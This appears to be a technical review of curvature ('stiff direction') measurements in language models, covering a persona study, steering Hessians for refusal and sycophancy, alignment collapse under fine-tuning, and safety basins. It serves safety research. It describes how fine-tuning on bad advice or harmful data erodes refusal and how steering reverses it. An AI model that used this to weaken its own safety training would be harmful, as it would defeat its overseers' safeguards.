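A result of 2 everywhere would be informative only if the method could return other values, so Nadaf tests the fitting program on two artificial curves, one quadratic and one quartic, at the same five distances and with the same floor. The program returns 2.00 for the quadratic curve and 4.00 for the quartic. Before the run, Nadaf had required a value above 3 for the quartic curve.

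These controls test only the arithmetic of the fit and none of the steps before it, which include changing the weights, running the model and adding up the divergences. A straight-line fit to the logarithms of an exact power law must return the right power unless the code has a bug or the floor removes too many points. One of Nadaf's appendices describes the controls as planted in the real model, but according to the detailed account they never use it.

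The random core went through the whole procedure, and its exponent of 2.002 fell inside the range of 1.6 to 2.4 that Nadaf set in advance. This shows that the procedure can find an ordinary minimum in the model, but no control shows that it would find a degenerate direction there.

One could easily build such a control by moving the weights along an ordinary direction by ε² instead of ε. The loss would then grow as ε⁴, so the full procedure should return 4.

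### Gradient power

The exponent does not depend on how stiff a direction is, so Nadaf needs another measure to compare the write core with the random core. A position within a core is a₁v₁ + … + a₈v₈, where v₁ to v₈ are the core's directions. Nadaf approximates the curvature along direction i by its gradient power eᵢ, the square of ∂L/∂aᵢ averaged over a few batches of text.

Under this definition, eᵢ should be zero, because the KL loss has its minimum at the starting weights on every batch and its gradient there is zero. A non-zero value can come only from rounding error or from taking the gradient at other weights, and the definition does not specify a point. At a small distance from the start, ∂L/∂aᵢ is roughly the curvature fᵢ times aᵢ, if we ignore interactions between directions. Its square is then proportional to fᵢ², so a direction with seven times the gradient power of another would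 have only about 2.6 times its curvature.

Nadaf's exponent fits confirm that the gradient powers are not curvatures. A quadratic direction is readable only if its loss at ε = 1 exceeds 10⁻⁸, which requires a curvature above 2 × 10⁻⁸. All eight write-core directions were readable, but their published gradient powers are about 10⁻¹⁵ or less, at least 20 million times too small to be curvatures.

The sevenfold figure for the write core is a ratio of summed gradient powers. It may well reflect a real difference in stiffness, but its size is uncertain. The exponent fits already contain a better estimate, because the curvature is 2c, where c is the fitted constant. In the ordinary column above, c is 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the curvature is 4 × 10⁻⁷. Another option is to square the gradient of log p(y), with y sampled from the model, instead of the gradient of the KL loss. The average of this square is exactly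 vᵀFv.

### The participation ratio

The participation ratio summarises how evenly the directions share the total:

PR = (Σeᵢ)²/Σeᵢ²

For eight directions, it ranges from 1, when only one direction has a nonzero value, to 8, when all the values are equal. Three invented sets of values illustrate this.

| Eight values | Sum | Sum of squares | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 8 | 64/8 = 8 |
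| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 | 9/3 = 3 |
| 9, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 16 | 88 | 256/88 = 2.9 |

The second and third sets have nearly the same ratio, but in the second, five directions have lost all their curvature, while in the third, one direction has gained a lot. The sums distinguish the two cases. Nadaf makes the same point and concludes that the write core resembles the third set, because its sum is larger than the random core's and even its flattest direction has more curvature than the random core's flattest.

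The problem with gradient power also affects the participation ratio, because squaring the curvatures makes them look far more concentrated than they are. If the values in the third set are squared curvatures, the curvatures themselves are 3 and seven 1s, and their participation ratio is 100/16, or 6.25.

The ratio also depends on the choice of axes. Suppose a plane has curvature 2 along one axis and 0 along the other, so the ratio is 1. Along the diagonals of the same plane, the curvature is 1 each and the ratio is 2. The write core's axes come from a singular value decomposition, which sorts directions by how much the organisms used them, whereas the random core's axes are arbitrary. This difference in axes could explain part of the difference in participation. Computing the eigenvalues of the 8-by-8 matrix of F within each core would remove the ambiguity.

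### The volume coefficient and its spring

Nadaf's third measure concerns how much of the core has a low loss. Near a minimum, the volume of the region where L is below a threshold t shrinks roughly as t^λ as t falls. Along one quadratic direction, the width of that region is proportional to t^½. Eight such directions give a volume proportional to t⁴, so λ = 4, while eight quartic directions would give λ = 2. If the loss did not change along the core, λ would be 0.

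To estimate λ, Nadaf runs a random walk through the core. Each step combines a pull towards lower loss, random noise, and a spring-like pull of strength γ back towards the start, which keeps the walk local. The estimate of λ is the average loss along the walk multiplied by τ, the weight on the loss.

The effect of the spring is easy to work out for a quadratic direction with curvature f. The walk settles into a normal distribution with variance 1/(τf + γ), so the average loss is ½f/(τf + γ). The direction then contributes

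½·τf/(τf + γ)

With a weak spring, this is ½ regardless of the curvature, as it should be. With a strong spring, it is about τf/2γ, which is close to zero for both ordinary and degenerate directions.

Nadaf's estimate for the write core is 0.00057, whereas an ordinary minimum would give 4. By this formula, the spring is about 7,000 times as strong as the pull from the loss, so Nadaf does not use the estimate to test for degeneracy. The walks were also short, with two chains of 50 steps each, and a walk too short to spread out gives a low estimate too.

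When the spring dominates, the coefficient is proportional to the summed curvature, so comparing two cores' coefficients compares their stiffness. Nadaf finds a ratio of nearly ten between the write core and the random core, but the random core's coefficient comes from a single value of τ, while the write core's is extrapolated from three values and is higher than the estimates at all three. Changing the arithmetic precision also changed the random core's coefficient by a factor of about five. Nadaf treats the ratio only as secondary support, which seems right.

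### Finding stiff directions from scratch

All these measures need candidate directions. To find the stiffest directions of a model without any candidates, one would ideally compute the eigenvectors of the Hessian, but for 14 billion weights the matrix has about 2 × 10²⁰ entries. Researchers instead compute its product with one vector at a time. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes along v:

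Hv ≈ [∇L(w + εv) − ∇L(w − εv)]/2ε

This takes two gradient computations and never forms H. For a known direction, the dot product of v with Hv gives the curvature.

Memory is the main obstacle. For models of 10 to 100 billion parameters, a single Hessian-vector product needs more memory than one graphics processor has, according to *HessFormer* (2025). The paper spreads the work over several processors and applies this method to a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, computed these products for models of up to 100 billion parameters. For a 7-billion-parameter model, one product over a thousandth of the dataset took 24 seconds.

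Lanczos iteration uses these products to estimate the largest and smallest eigenvalues of H. It starts with a random unit vector q₁, multiplies it by H, and removes the part of the result that lies along q₁. Rescaling what remains to length 1 gives q₂. Each later step does the same with the newest vector, but removes the parts along the last two vectors. The dot products and lengths from these steps form a small matrix whose largest and smallest eigenvalues approximate those of H.

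The two-weight example from the start of the report, with curvatures 100 and 1, needs only two steps. Starting from q₁ = (0.6, 0.8):

1. Hq₁ = (60, 0.8), and its dot product with q₁ is 36.64.
2. Subtracting 36.64·q₁ leaves (38.016, −28.512), which has length 47.52. Dividing by that length gives q₂ = (0.8, −0.6).
3. Hq₂ = (80, −0.6), and its dot product with q₂ is 64.36.

The small matrix has 36.64 and 64.36 on its diagonal and 47.52 in both entries off the diagonal. Its eigenvalues are 100 and 1, the same as those of H. In a large model, a few dozen steps are often enough to find the directions of highest curvature.

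Rounding errors gradually make the vectors less perpendicular, and the method then returns duplicate eigenvalues, known as ghosts. Azizi and colleagues avoid them by making each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones. They use 40 steps and 12 prompts, which takes about 40 seconds per layer. The flattest directions are harder to find because Lanczos iteration finds the extreme eigenvalues first, and when some eigenvalues are negative, those closest to zero lie in the middle of the range. Meterez and colleagues needed very long runs to resolve eigenvalues over six orders of magnitude in their small model.

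*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* shrinks the gradients instead. For each weight matrix, it multiplies the gradient by a random matrix of +1s and −1s, which reduces it to 4,096 numbers, and builds the Fisher matrix from 100 of these shortened gradients. Random projection roughly preserves lengths and angles, but it adds an error of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, to each cosine. That error is nearly as large as the cosines Nadaf measured for first training steps. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* suggests projection noise as one reason its score failed to single out one of its datasets.

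The sample size is another limit. A matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, even if the model's true curvature is spread over thousands of directions. Guo and colleagues also use 100 safety examples.

Both papers treat each weight matrix separately, which leaves out any interaction between layers. Granziol and Juarev found that such block-by-block approximations of the Hessian can have errors as large as the Hessian itself. For the write core, the missing terms would include any reinforcement between its 48 matrices.

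### Numerical precision

In the formula for Hv, a smaller step ε reduces the error from higher derivatives, which scales as ε², but increases the rounding error, which scales as 1/ε. Granziol and Juarev calculate that the best step in 32-bit arithmetic is 0.001 to 0.01, with a typical error of about 10⁻⁵. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, it is about 0.1, with an error of about 10⁻². They also show that a finite step measures a weighted average of the curvature between w − εv and w + εv, with the most weight at w.

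Low-precision arithmetic can erase a small perturbation. Nadaf's shortest step, 0.25, spread evenly over the roughly two billion weights in the 48 matrices, would change each weight by about 0.000006. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart, so rounding would erase most of these changes. Nadaf runs the model in 32-bit arithmetic and sums the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary in 64-bit. Keeping only the most likely tokens would save time but distort the smallest losses, and therefore the exponent.

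### Curvature depends on how the weights are scaled

Even an exact curvature depends on the scale of the weights, which is arbitrary. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) gives the standard example, a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. But a step of a given length in the first layer now has a tenth of its former effect, so the curvature there falls by a factor of 100, while the curvature in the second layer rises by the same factor.

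*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) describes a rescaling by Dinh and colleagues (2017) that changes the measured curvature without changing how well the network generalises. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) states that if multiplying each weight i by sᵢ preserves the function, the gradient for that weight is divided by sᵢ. Differentiating again shows that its curvature is divided by sᵢ².

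Researchers have since proposed measures that correct for this, and *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) lists several. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) proves that a measure using the true Fisher information does not change under smooth changes of coordinates. The measure does change under rescaling when it uses the usual shortcut, the diagonal of the empirical Fisher, though much less than raw curvature does.

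Nadaf gives scale dependence as one reason for measuring the exponent. Rescaling the weights changes c in c·ε^β but leaves β alone, as does any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Comparing curvature with that of the random core only partly removes the scale dependence. In Qwen's feed-forward blocks, multiplying the matrix that feeds the hidden units by any factor and dividing the output matrix by the same factor leaves the predictions unchanged. If every matrix in the two cores changed by the same factor, the ratio of their curvatures would stay the same. Different factors for different layers or units could change the ratio, because the two cores do not use all the weights in the same proportions.

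Raw curvature, measured in the weights as released, is still relevant to how a model responds to fine-tuning, even though a rescaled copy with identical predictions would have different curvatures. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* proves that no standard optimiser follows an equivalent path after such a rescaling, so the scaling of a developer's model affects where fine-tuning takes it.

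## Curvature measured for refusal, sycophancy and other safety behaviours

Nadaf measured one persona in one 14-billion-parameter model. Other researchers have looked for stiff directions tied to refusal, sycophancy and safety training, some by moving activations and others by moving weights. Their results bear on whether stiffness has much to do with a behaviour, because a direction could be stiff only because the network amplifies any movement along it.

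### The steering Hessian

An experimenter can change a model's behaviour by adding a steering vector to the residual stream. The standard way to compute the vector is a difference of means called contrastive activation addition (CAA). Azizi and colleagues cite earlier work in which CAA vectors shifted behaviour the wrong way on 30 to 50% of inputs. They suspected that a small stiff part of each vector was responsible.

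Azizi and colleagues computed the steering Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of their first-token loss with respect to the steering vector. Its Fisher term, which they say typically dominates, reflects how strongly the later layers amplify each direction and does not depend on the target token. They conclude that stiffness comes from the network's computation, not from the concept.

The experiments covered three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) and four tasks: expressing positive sentiment, correcting a user's misconception instead of flattering them, replying respectfully to provocation, and refusing harmful requests. With three layers per model and task, this made 36 conditions. Each condition used 20 pairs of examples to build the contrastive activation addition (CAA) vector, 12 prompts to estimate the Hessian and 100 other prompts for testing. The 15 directions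 with the largest absolute curvature formed the stiff subspace.

The condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature, ranged from 50 to 3,727. It is unreliable because it depends on the smallest eigenvalue that Lanczos iteration finds. For refusal at layer 10 of Qwen, it rose from 766 with 20 Lanczos steps to 1,488 with 80, but the main results give 673 with 40 steps. The ratio of the largest curvature to the 16th largest is more reliable. It ranged from 1.7 to 12.3, with a median of 4, so curvature falls fairly gradually, without a sharp drop after the first few directions.

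That ratio also varies between tasks at the same layer. At layer 10 of Qwen, it was 3.0 for toxicity, 4.1 for sycophancy and 8.9 for refusal. The prompts and steering vectors also differed, so the concept may not be the cause, but the weights alone do not determine the stiffness. A direct test would compare the stiff subspaces of different tasks at one layer, but Azizi and colleagues compared subspaces only for two choices of target token within one task.

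### Reversal along stiff and random directions

To test what the stiff part of each CAA vector does, Azizi and colleagues projected the vector onto the stiff subspace, rescaled the projection to the vector's original length and steered with it. The model then assigned an unwanted first token more probability than the target token on 53 to 100% of inputs, depending on the condition. The researchers describe this as a reversal of the intended behaviour in all 36 conditions.

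| Steering vector | Sycophancy task, three layers | Refusal task, three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Stiff part, Qwen | 53%, 84%, 96% | 99%, 97%, 99% |
| Stiff part, Llama | 99%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Stiff part, Mistral | 88%, 76%, 86% | 69%, 72%, 61% |
| Random vectors, most conditions on all tasks | 60 to 86% | 60 to 86% |

The random-vector results in the last row of the table weaken much of the claim. In most conditions, random vectors gave the unwanted token more probability on 60 to 86% of inputs, and the stiff part exceeded 86% in only 17 of the 36 conditions. The results for Llama and for refusal in Qwen still stand out from those of random vectors, but Mistral's refusal results look similar to them.

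The scoring may explain why random vectors performed so badly. The score is the target token's probability minus the unwanted token's, and the published formula does not subtract the same difference for the unsteered model. If the unsteered model already prefers the unwanted token on 70% of inputs, a vector with no effect would score 70%.

Where the stiff part does stand out, amplification alone cannot explain the result. Curvature is the same for a vector and its negative, so erratic amplification should push some inputs one way and some the other, rather than reverse all of them. Azizi and colleagues suggest that the stiff part picks up surface features of the examples, such as wording and format, which can correlate with the opposite behaviour, but they did not test this separately.

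Tests on whole answers also gave different results from tests on first tokens. On 100 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill a process in Linux, steering with the stiff part made Qwen and Llama refuse 95 to 97% of the time. In the first-token test, the same kind of vector had appeared to weaken refusal. At higher strength, most of the output on the refusal task was incoherent. Large movements along stiff directions evidently disrupt these models, but it is less clear that they move a particular behaviour in a particular direction.

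### Deleting the stiff part of a vector

There is better evidence for deleting the part of each CAA vector that lies in the stiff subspace. This part accounted for 1 to 5% of the vector's squared length, and subtracting it left a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.974 to the original. Azizi and colleagues then generated whole answers in 25 conditions across sentiment, sycophancy and refusal, and the trimmed vector outperformed the original in all of them.

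CAA vectors meant to strengthen refusal cut Qwen's refusal rate from 78% without steering to 36–44%, while the trimmed vectors raised it to 88–98%. Llama's rate fell from 62% without steering to 24–52% with CAA, and rose to 74–76% with the trimmed vectors. For Qwen at layer 10, deleting a single direction raised refusal from 44% to 90%. Gains on sycophancy were much smaller. In a rerun with 200 answers per condition, the reported improvement in the honesty score ranged from 0.011 to 0.089 on a scale of 0 to 1.

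Deleting the stiff part did more than correct a vector with the wrong sign. Negating Qwen's layer-10 vector gave 68% refusal, compared with 98% after the deletion. However, no control deleted an equally large part of the vector along other directions. The closest control removed the directions in which activations vary most on ordinary text. It gave a worse first-token score than deleting the stiff part did, but was tested in only one condition.

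Two figures in the paper make the stiff part look more important than it is. One is an up to 12-fold reduction in curvature, which compares the worst cases before and after deletion. A CAA vector would have the largest curvature only if it lay entirely along the stiffest direction. Suppose that 5% of its squared length lies in the stiff subspace, and that the largest curvature is four times the 16th largest. The vector's curvature before deletion is then at most 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15 times the 16th largest. Deletion lowers this upper limit to the 16th largest curvature, a reduction of only 13%.

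In Llama, deleting the stiff part of the CAA vector reduced the shift in the next-token distribution by a factor of three to four. This is fairer evidence of the stiff part's effect than the test of that part alone, which moved the distribution by about 19 nats, about as much as the full CAA vector. Azizi and colleagues infer from that match that 2.6% of the vector's squared length caused nearly all of the shift. But they define the stiff vector as rescaled to full length, which would make it about six times longer than it is inside the CAA vector.

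They also examined a refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had found in 2024, which produced 100% refusal without any trimming. In Qwen, 0.44% of its squared length lay in the stiff subspace, compared with 0.42% (15/3,584) for a random direction in the model's 3,584 dimensions. In Llama the share was 1.30%, compared with 0.37% for a random direction. A direction can therefore control refusal very well while lying almost entirely outside the stiff subspace.

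### Optimised directions against random ones

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison with random directions in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, though they tested concepts such as C++ syntax, not safety behaviours. For each prompt and concept, they optimised steering vectors of 20 different lengths to make a target answer more likely and the original answer less likely. They used the main direction among these vectors as an axis and the next two to define a plane perpendicular to it. They then measured the loss at points along the axis and around the plane, and repeated the measurement with random directions.

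In Gemma-2B-IT at layer 9, the average loss varied by 6.05 along the optimised axis and by 1.59 along the random one. Around the plane it varied by 0.51 and 0.07, respectively. These ranges depend on both slope and curvature, so they do not measure curvature alone. The comparison also has the same selection problem as the write core, because the optimised axis was selected for its effect on this loss. Directions optimised for an unrelated answer would be a more informative control.

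Gao and colleagues' results support the idea that the effect of steering depends heavily on the input. They took pairs of prompts and compared the activation shifts that would express a given concept in each. Pairs with more similar shifts did not express the concept at more similar steering strengths (the correlation was −0.034). A curvature averaged over 12 prompts may therefore not describe any single prompt well.

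### How fine-tuning could bend towards stiff directions

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* gives stiff directions a much larger role. It argues that safety depends on a few stiff directions in the weights, and that fine-tuning on harmless data curves towards them even when it starts out at right angles to them. Let F be the Fisher information on safe answers, g the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and G the Hessian of that loss. The argument rests on three conditions, together called the Alignment Instability Condition:

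1. **Low-rank sensitivity:** the d stiffest directions each have curvature of at least λ, and the other eigenvalues of F add up to no more than a small number ε.
2. **Initial orthogonality:** the part of g that lies in the span of those d directions has length ε or less.
3. **Curvature coupling:** the vector Gg has a substantial part in that span. Formally, ‖F^½·P·G·g‖ ≥ γ, where P projects onto the span.

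Gg describes how the gradient changes as the weights move along it. Under gradient flow, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights after time t satisfy

w(t) − w(0) = −t·g + ½t²·Gg + O(t³)

By the second condition, the first term has almost no component in the span of the stiff directions. The second term does have a component there, which grows as t². The safety loss is quadratic in the distance moved along a stiff direction, so the loss grows as t⁴.

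In an example with two weights, a and b, that start at zero, the safety loss is 50a² and the fine-tuning loss is −b + ab. The initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss is (0, −1), so training first increases b, which does not affect safety. But the fine-tuning loss has slope b along a, so as b grows, training also makes a negative. After a short time t, b is about t, a is about −t²/2, and the safety loss is about 12.5t⁴. Doubling the time from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the safety loss by a factor of 16, from 0.00125 to 0.02.

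This fourth power describes growth over training time, not distance. The curvature exponent along a is still 2, so the direction is stiff, not degenerate. The law also requires the initial gradient to be very nearly orthogonal to the stiff span. If part of the gradient lies inside the span, that part dominates at first and the loss initially grows as t².

The proof has a gap because it subtracts an error of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. With equal constants, the error at t = 0.01 is 100 times the t⁴ term that is supposed to dominate, so the bound guarantees nothing. The law would hold if movement outside the stiff span had no effect on safe answers, as in the example, but the first condition requires only that the curvature there be small.

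The theory also depends on the starting model already being optimal at safety. An appendix weakens this assumption, requiring only that the loss after a small change is at least the quadratic estimate minus a cubic error. The slope at the starting model must still be zero, because otherwise a short enough step downhill would take the loss below that limit. The experiments take their safe answers from a public dataset, and a released model is unlikely to be exactly optimal on them.

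### The overlap score and the untested law

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* tests whether movement along high-curvature directions predicts damage to safety. It defines an overlap score, xᵀFx, where x is the weight change from fine-tuning, reduced to fewer dimensions by random projection. Up to projection error, this score is twice the second-order estimate of the safety loss. Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B were each fine-tuned on seven datasets, once by updating all the weights and once with LoRA. Another model then rated their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

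| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, full | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Random general instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| Maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Instructions selected to break safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
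| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Under full fine-tuning, the overlap score was clearly higher for the bad advice and the harmful answers than for the three harmless datasets. It was not distinctly high for the instructions selected to break safety, although they did about as much damage as the bad advice. Maths problems raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42, which also does not fit with a low score for harmless data.

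The score also depends on both the direction and the size of the weight change. Doubling the change quadruples the score, so a dataset could score highly just because it moved the weights further. Comparing the score with the size of the change alone would show how much the stiff directions add. The score can only be computed after training, so it could flag a fine-tuned model before anyone tests it but can't be used to screen datasets in advance.

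With LoRA, the overlap score showed no clear relation to harm. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* suggests that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, which would make the original model's Fisher information a poor guide. It also suggests that LoRA may strengthen the curvature coupling. Neither explanation has been tested. The missing relation matters for the persona measurement because Nadaf's three organisms are all LoRA fine-tunes, and two of them learned from the same kinds of medical and financial advice. Movement along the original model's stiff directions may be a weak indicator of how harmful such a fine-tune becomes.

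No experiment tested the fourth-power law, because that would require measuring the safety loss repeatedly during training, and the paper measures only finished models. Its direct evidence is for the first condition, that the eigenvalues of F fall off steeply. It did not compute the coupling, which would have taken too much compute. A high final score could also come from either a path that curved into the stiff span or one that headed there from the first step. Saving the weights every few steps would help tell these apart, because a plot of log loss against log time should have a slope of about 4 if the path curved and 2 if it headed there from the first step.

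### Safety basins

An older approach is to move the weights in random directions and find where safety fails. Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measuring the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests the model complies with. They found a safety basin, a region around the original weights in which the model stays safe. *AsFT* (2025) gives a formal definition. For two random unit directions d₁ and d₂, the basin is the set of points w + αd₁ + βd₂, within fixed limits on α and β, where the attack success rate is at or below a threshold.

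Peng and colleagues summarised a basin with a score called VISAGE, which averages the safety margin over points along three random directions. LLaMA3-8B-instruct scored highest, followed by LLaMA2-7B-chat, Mistral-7B-instruct and Vicuna-7B. The models' attack success rates before any perturbation were close, so ordinary testing had missed this difference. Later work used VISAGE to judge defences. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a score of 56.1 for its own method, well above the alternatives tested.

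The width of a basin along random directions reflects average curvature, so it doesn't show how unevenly that curvature is spread. Two models with the same total curvature should have basins of similar width, even if one spreads it evenly and the other concentrates it in ten directions. In the earlier million-weight example, a given rise in loss takes about 300 times less distance along a stiff direction than along a random one. Fine-tuning does not move the weights at random, so a wide basin is only weak evidence that safety behaviour will survive it. Also, the attack success rate only counts failures, so it can stay at zero while the underlying probabilities change substantially.

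Stiff directions can still strongly affect how much a random perturbation changes the loss. In *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) studied a method that fine-tunes a model by trying about 30 random weight changes at a time and moving towards those that earn more reward. They argue that it works on models with billions of weights because a few stiff directions govern most of the improvement. In their toy model, 16 of 128 directions have curvature 1 and the rest have 0.05. On average, the 16 stiff directions contain an eighth of a random change's squared length but account for 16/(16 + 5.6), or 74%, of the change in loss. Liang and colleagues did not measure the curvature of a real language model, and their rewards were for maths, science and commonsense questions, so their results only indirectly support the idea that safety behaviours have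 few stiff directions.

### Training drift that avoids the stiffest directions

Training does not always move a model's weights mainly along the directions of highest curvature. Xu (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, trained a model with 51 million weights from scratch on simple stories mixed with a memory task. In each block of the network, a single direction accounted for 78 to 81% of the squared drift from the starting weights. This direction was almost orthogonal to the leading eigenvector of the Fisher information, with an overlap of about 0.001.

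Xu compared this drift direction with ten random directions at several points in two training runs, and its curvature was still between 1.3 and 41 times their average. The ratios were highest soon after Xu doubled the weight of the memory task in the loss. Individual gradients barely pointed along the drift direction, but AdamW, the version of Adam used for training, accumulated a weak, persistent tendency over thousands of steps.

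These two findings are compatible because random directions have so little curvature. In the million-weight example, a direction needs a cosine of only 0.009 with the stiff subspace to have seven times the curvature of a random direction. The write core, with its sevenfold ratio, could therefore be nearly orthogonal to the model's stiffest directions. Xu's ratios also show that ordinary training can produce a sevenfold difference without any bad data or persona, at least in a small model trained from scratch.

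In *The Geometry of Learning*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) compared the weights of 14 pairs of models before and after real safety and instruction training, but did not measure curvature. For the matrices that write into the residual stream, they measured how much of the weight change lay along the 50 directions that the final layer converts most strongly into logits. This share was only 1.10 times what random orientation would give. For two of the matrices that read from the stream, the share along the main directions of the incoming activations was 2.08 times the random value.

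The pattern on the reading side also appeared late in pretraining and under three different training objectives applied to a smaller model. Ruscio and Thompson attribute it to the stage of training rather than to what the training teaches. Some of the geometry that looks specific to a behaviour may therefore come from training in general, which strengthens the case for using a harmless fine-tune as the control for the write core.

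### Where the measurements agree and differ

| Study | What moves | Loss or score | How the directions were chosen | Comparison with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azizi and colleagues | Activations | First-token loss | Highest curvature | Random vectors also favoured the unwanted token on 60 to 86% of inputs |
| Gao and colleagues | Activations | Loss on a target answer | Optimised for that loss | Loss range of 6.05 against 1.59 along the axis |
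| *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* | Weights | Log-probability of safe answers | Highest curvature | In theory only |
| Peng and colleagues | Weights | Attack success rate | At random | All directions are random |
| Xu | Weights | Training loss | Drift during training | 1.3 to 41 times as stiff |
| Nadaf | Weights | KL divergence from the original model | Changes made by fine-tuning | About seven times the gradient power |

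Both studies that estimated a whole spectrum found that the loss curves much more sharply along a few directions than along most others. The studies that took their directions from training or optimisation found that the loss changes more along them than along random ones. Only Xu's ratios are similar in kind to Nadaf's, and even those use a different loss. Activation and weight curvatures are also not interchangeable.

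The sharpest disagreement is over what stiff directions represent. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* treats them as the place where safety resides, while Azizi and colleagues treat them as directions that the network amplifies regardless of the behaviour. Both views predict that moving along these directions will disrupt refusal, so observing disruption does not distinguish between them. A better test would compare the stiffest directions for safe answers with those for ordinary answers to harmless questions. If the two sets largely coincide, the amplification view is probably right, and high curvature on safe answers would be poor evidence that a direction is specifically related to safety.

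## What a stiff direction implies for removing a behaviour

If a network amplifies some directions whatever the behaviour, stiffness may have little to do with how hard a behaviour is to remove. Nadaf's measurements don't show that a stiff persona must be hard to remove, or that one edit to its stiffest direction would remove it. Within limits, they do support two conclusions that would help a developer: a persona can't shift without changing the model's predictions, and a penalty on those changes can restrain the shift.

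### Whether a persona can shift unnoticed

Nadaf concludes from the exponents of 2 that there is no degenerate direction along which the persona could be removed from the model, but adds that this covers only the kinds of degeneracy the method can detect.

Nadaf measured the exponent along each of the write core's eight directions separately, which could miss a degenerate combination of them. Suppose two of the directions have coordinates a and b, and the loss is ½(a + b)². The exponent is 2 along each, but moving a up and b down by the same amount leaves the loss at zero. Exact cancellation seems unlikely in a real model, but near-cancellation would be enough to hide a shift. The eigenvalues of the 8-by-8 Fisher matrix within the core would show whether such a combination exists, because no combination is degenerate if the smallest eigenvalue is clearly above zero.

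Even without any degeneracy, the change in the predictions may be too small to notice. Moving one unit along a direction with a curvature of 0.000001 raises the loss by only 0.0000005 nats per token.

### What a penalty can hold in place

A developer can add a penalty to the fine-tuning loss equal to μ times the KL divergence from the original model. Along a direction with curvature h, the penalty is ½μhx² at distance x. If training pushes the weights along that direction with a constant force f, they settle where the penalty's gradient balances the force, at x = f/(μh). Under the same force, the weights move a seventh as far along a direction with seven times the curvature.

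But the forces are usually unequal, because force and curvature depend on the same Jacobian J, which gives the change in the logits as the weights move. Let z = Jv be the change in the logits per unit step along v. For one token, with predicted probabilities p and a vector y that is 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere,

force = zᵀ(y − p)

curvature = zᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)z

Doubling z doubles the force and quadruples the curvature. If a direction is seven times as stiff only because its z is √7 ≈ 2.6 times as large, training also pushes along it 2.6 times as hard. The table compares the two cases, with μ = 1.

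| | Ordinary direction | Stiff, equal force | Stiff, force from the same Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Force | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.026 |
| Distance moved | 0.01 | 0.0014 | 0.0038 |
| Change in the logits | 0.01 | 0.0038 | 0.01 |
| KL divergence at rest | 0.00005 | 0.000007 | 0.00005 |

In the last column, the penalty shortens the movement in the weights along the stiff direction, but the logits change just as much as along the ordinary direction. Without a penalty, the first steps of plain gradient descent would move the weights 2.6 times as far along the stiff direction and change the logits seven times as much. Stiffness therefore doesn't protect a behaviour when the direction affects the model's predictions on the fine-tuning data and the reference texts in the same way. A penalty is most effective when a direction strongly affects predictions on the reference texts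 but has little effect on the fine-tuning loss.

Experiments confirm that training pushes along stiff directions. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) found that, soon after training starts, the gradient lies mostly in the span of the top few Hessian eigenvectors, as many as there are classes in the data. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) describes the share of the gradient in that span as staying near 1 for the rest of training.

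A direction can have a large share of the gradient but account for little of the movement. The gradient along a direction scales with both its curvature and the distance left to travel, so a direction with curvature 100 and 0.01 units left has the same gradient as one with curvature 1 and a full unit left. This may be why Xu's small model drifted almost at right angles to its stiffest direction. *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) ranks Hessian eigenvectors by their share of the gradient instead of their curvature, because the two rankings can differ.

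### Removal starts from the fine-tuned weights

Nadaf's behavioural loss is lowest at the weights before fine-tuning, so undoing the changes that fine-tuning made brings it back to zero. By this measure, stiffness helps removal, because undoing one unit of change lowers the loss by 3.5 along a direction with curvature 7, compared with 0.5 along a direction with curvature 1.

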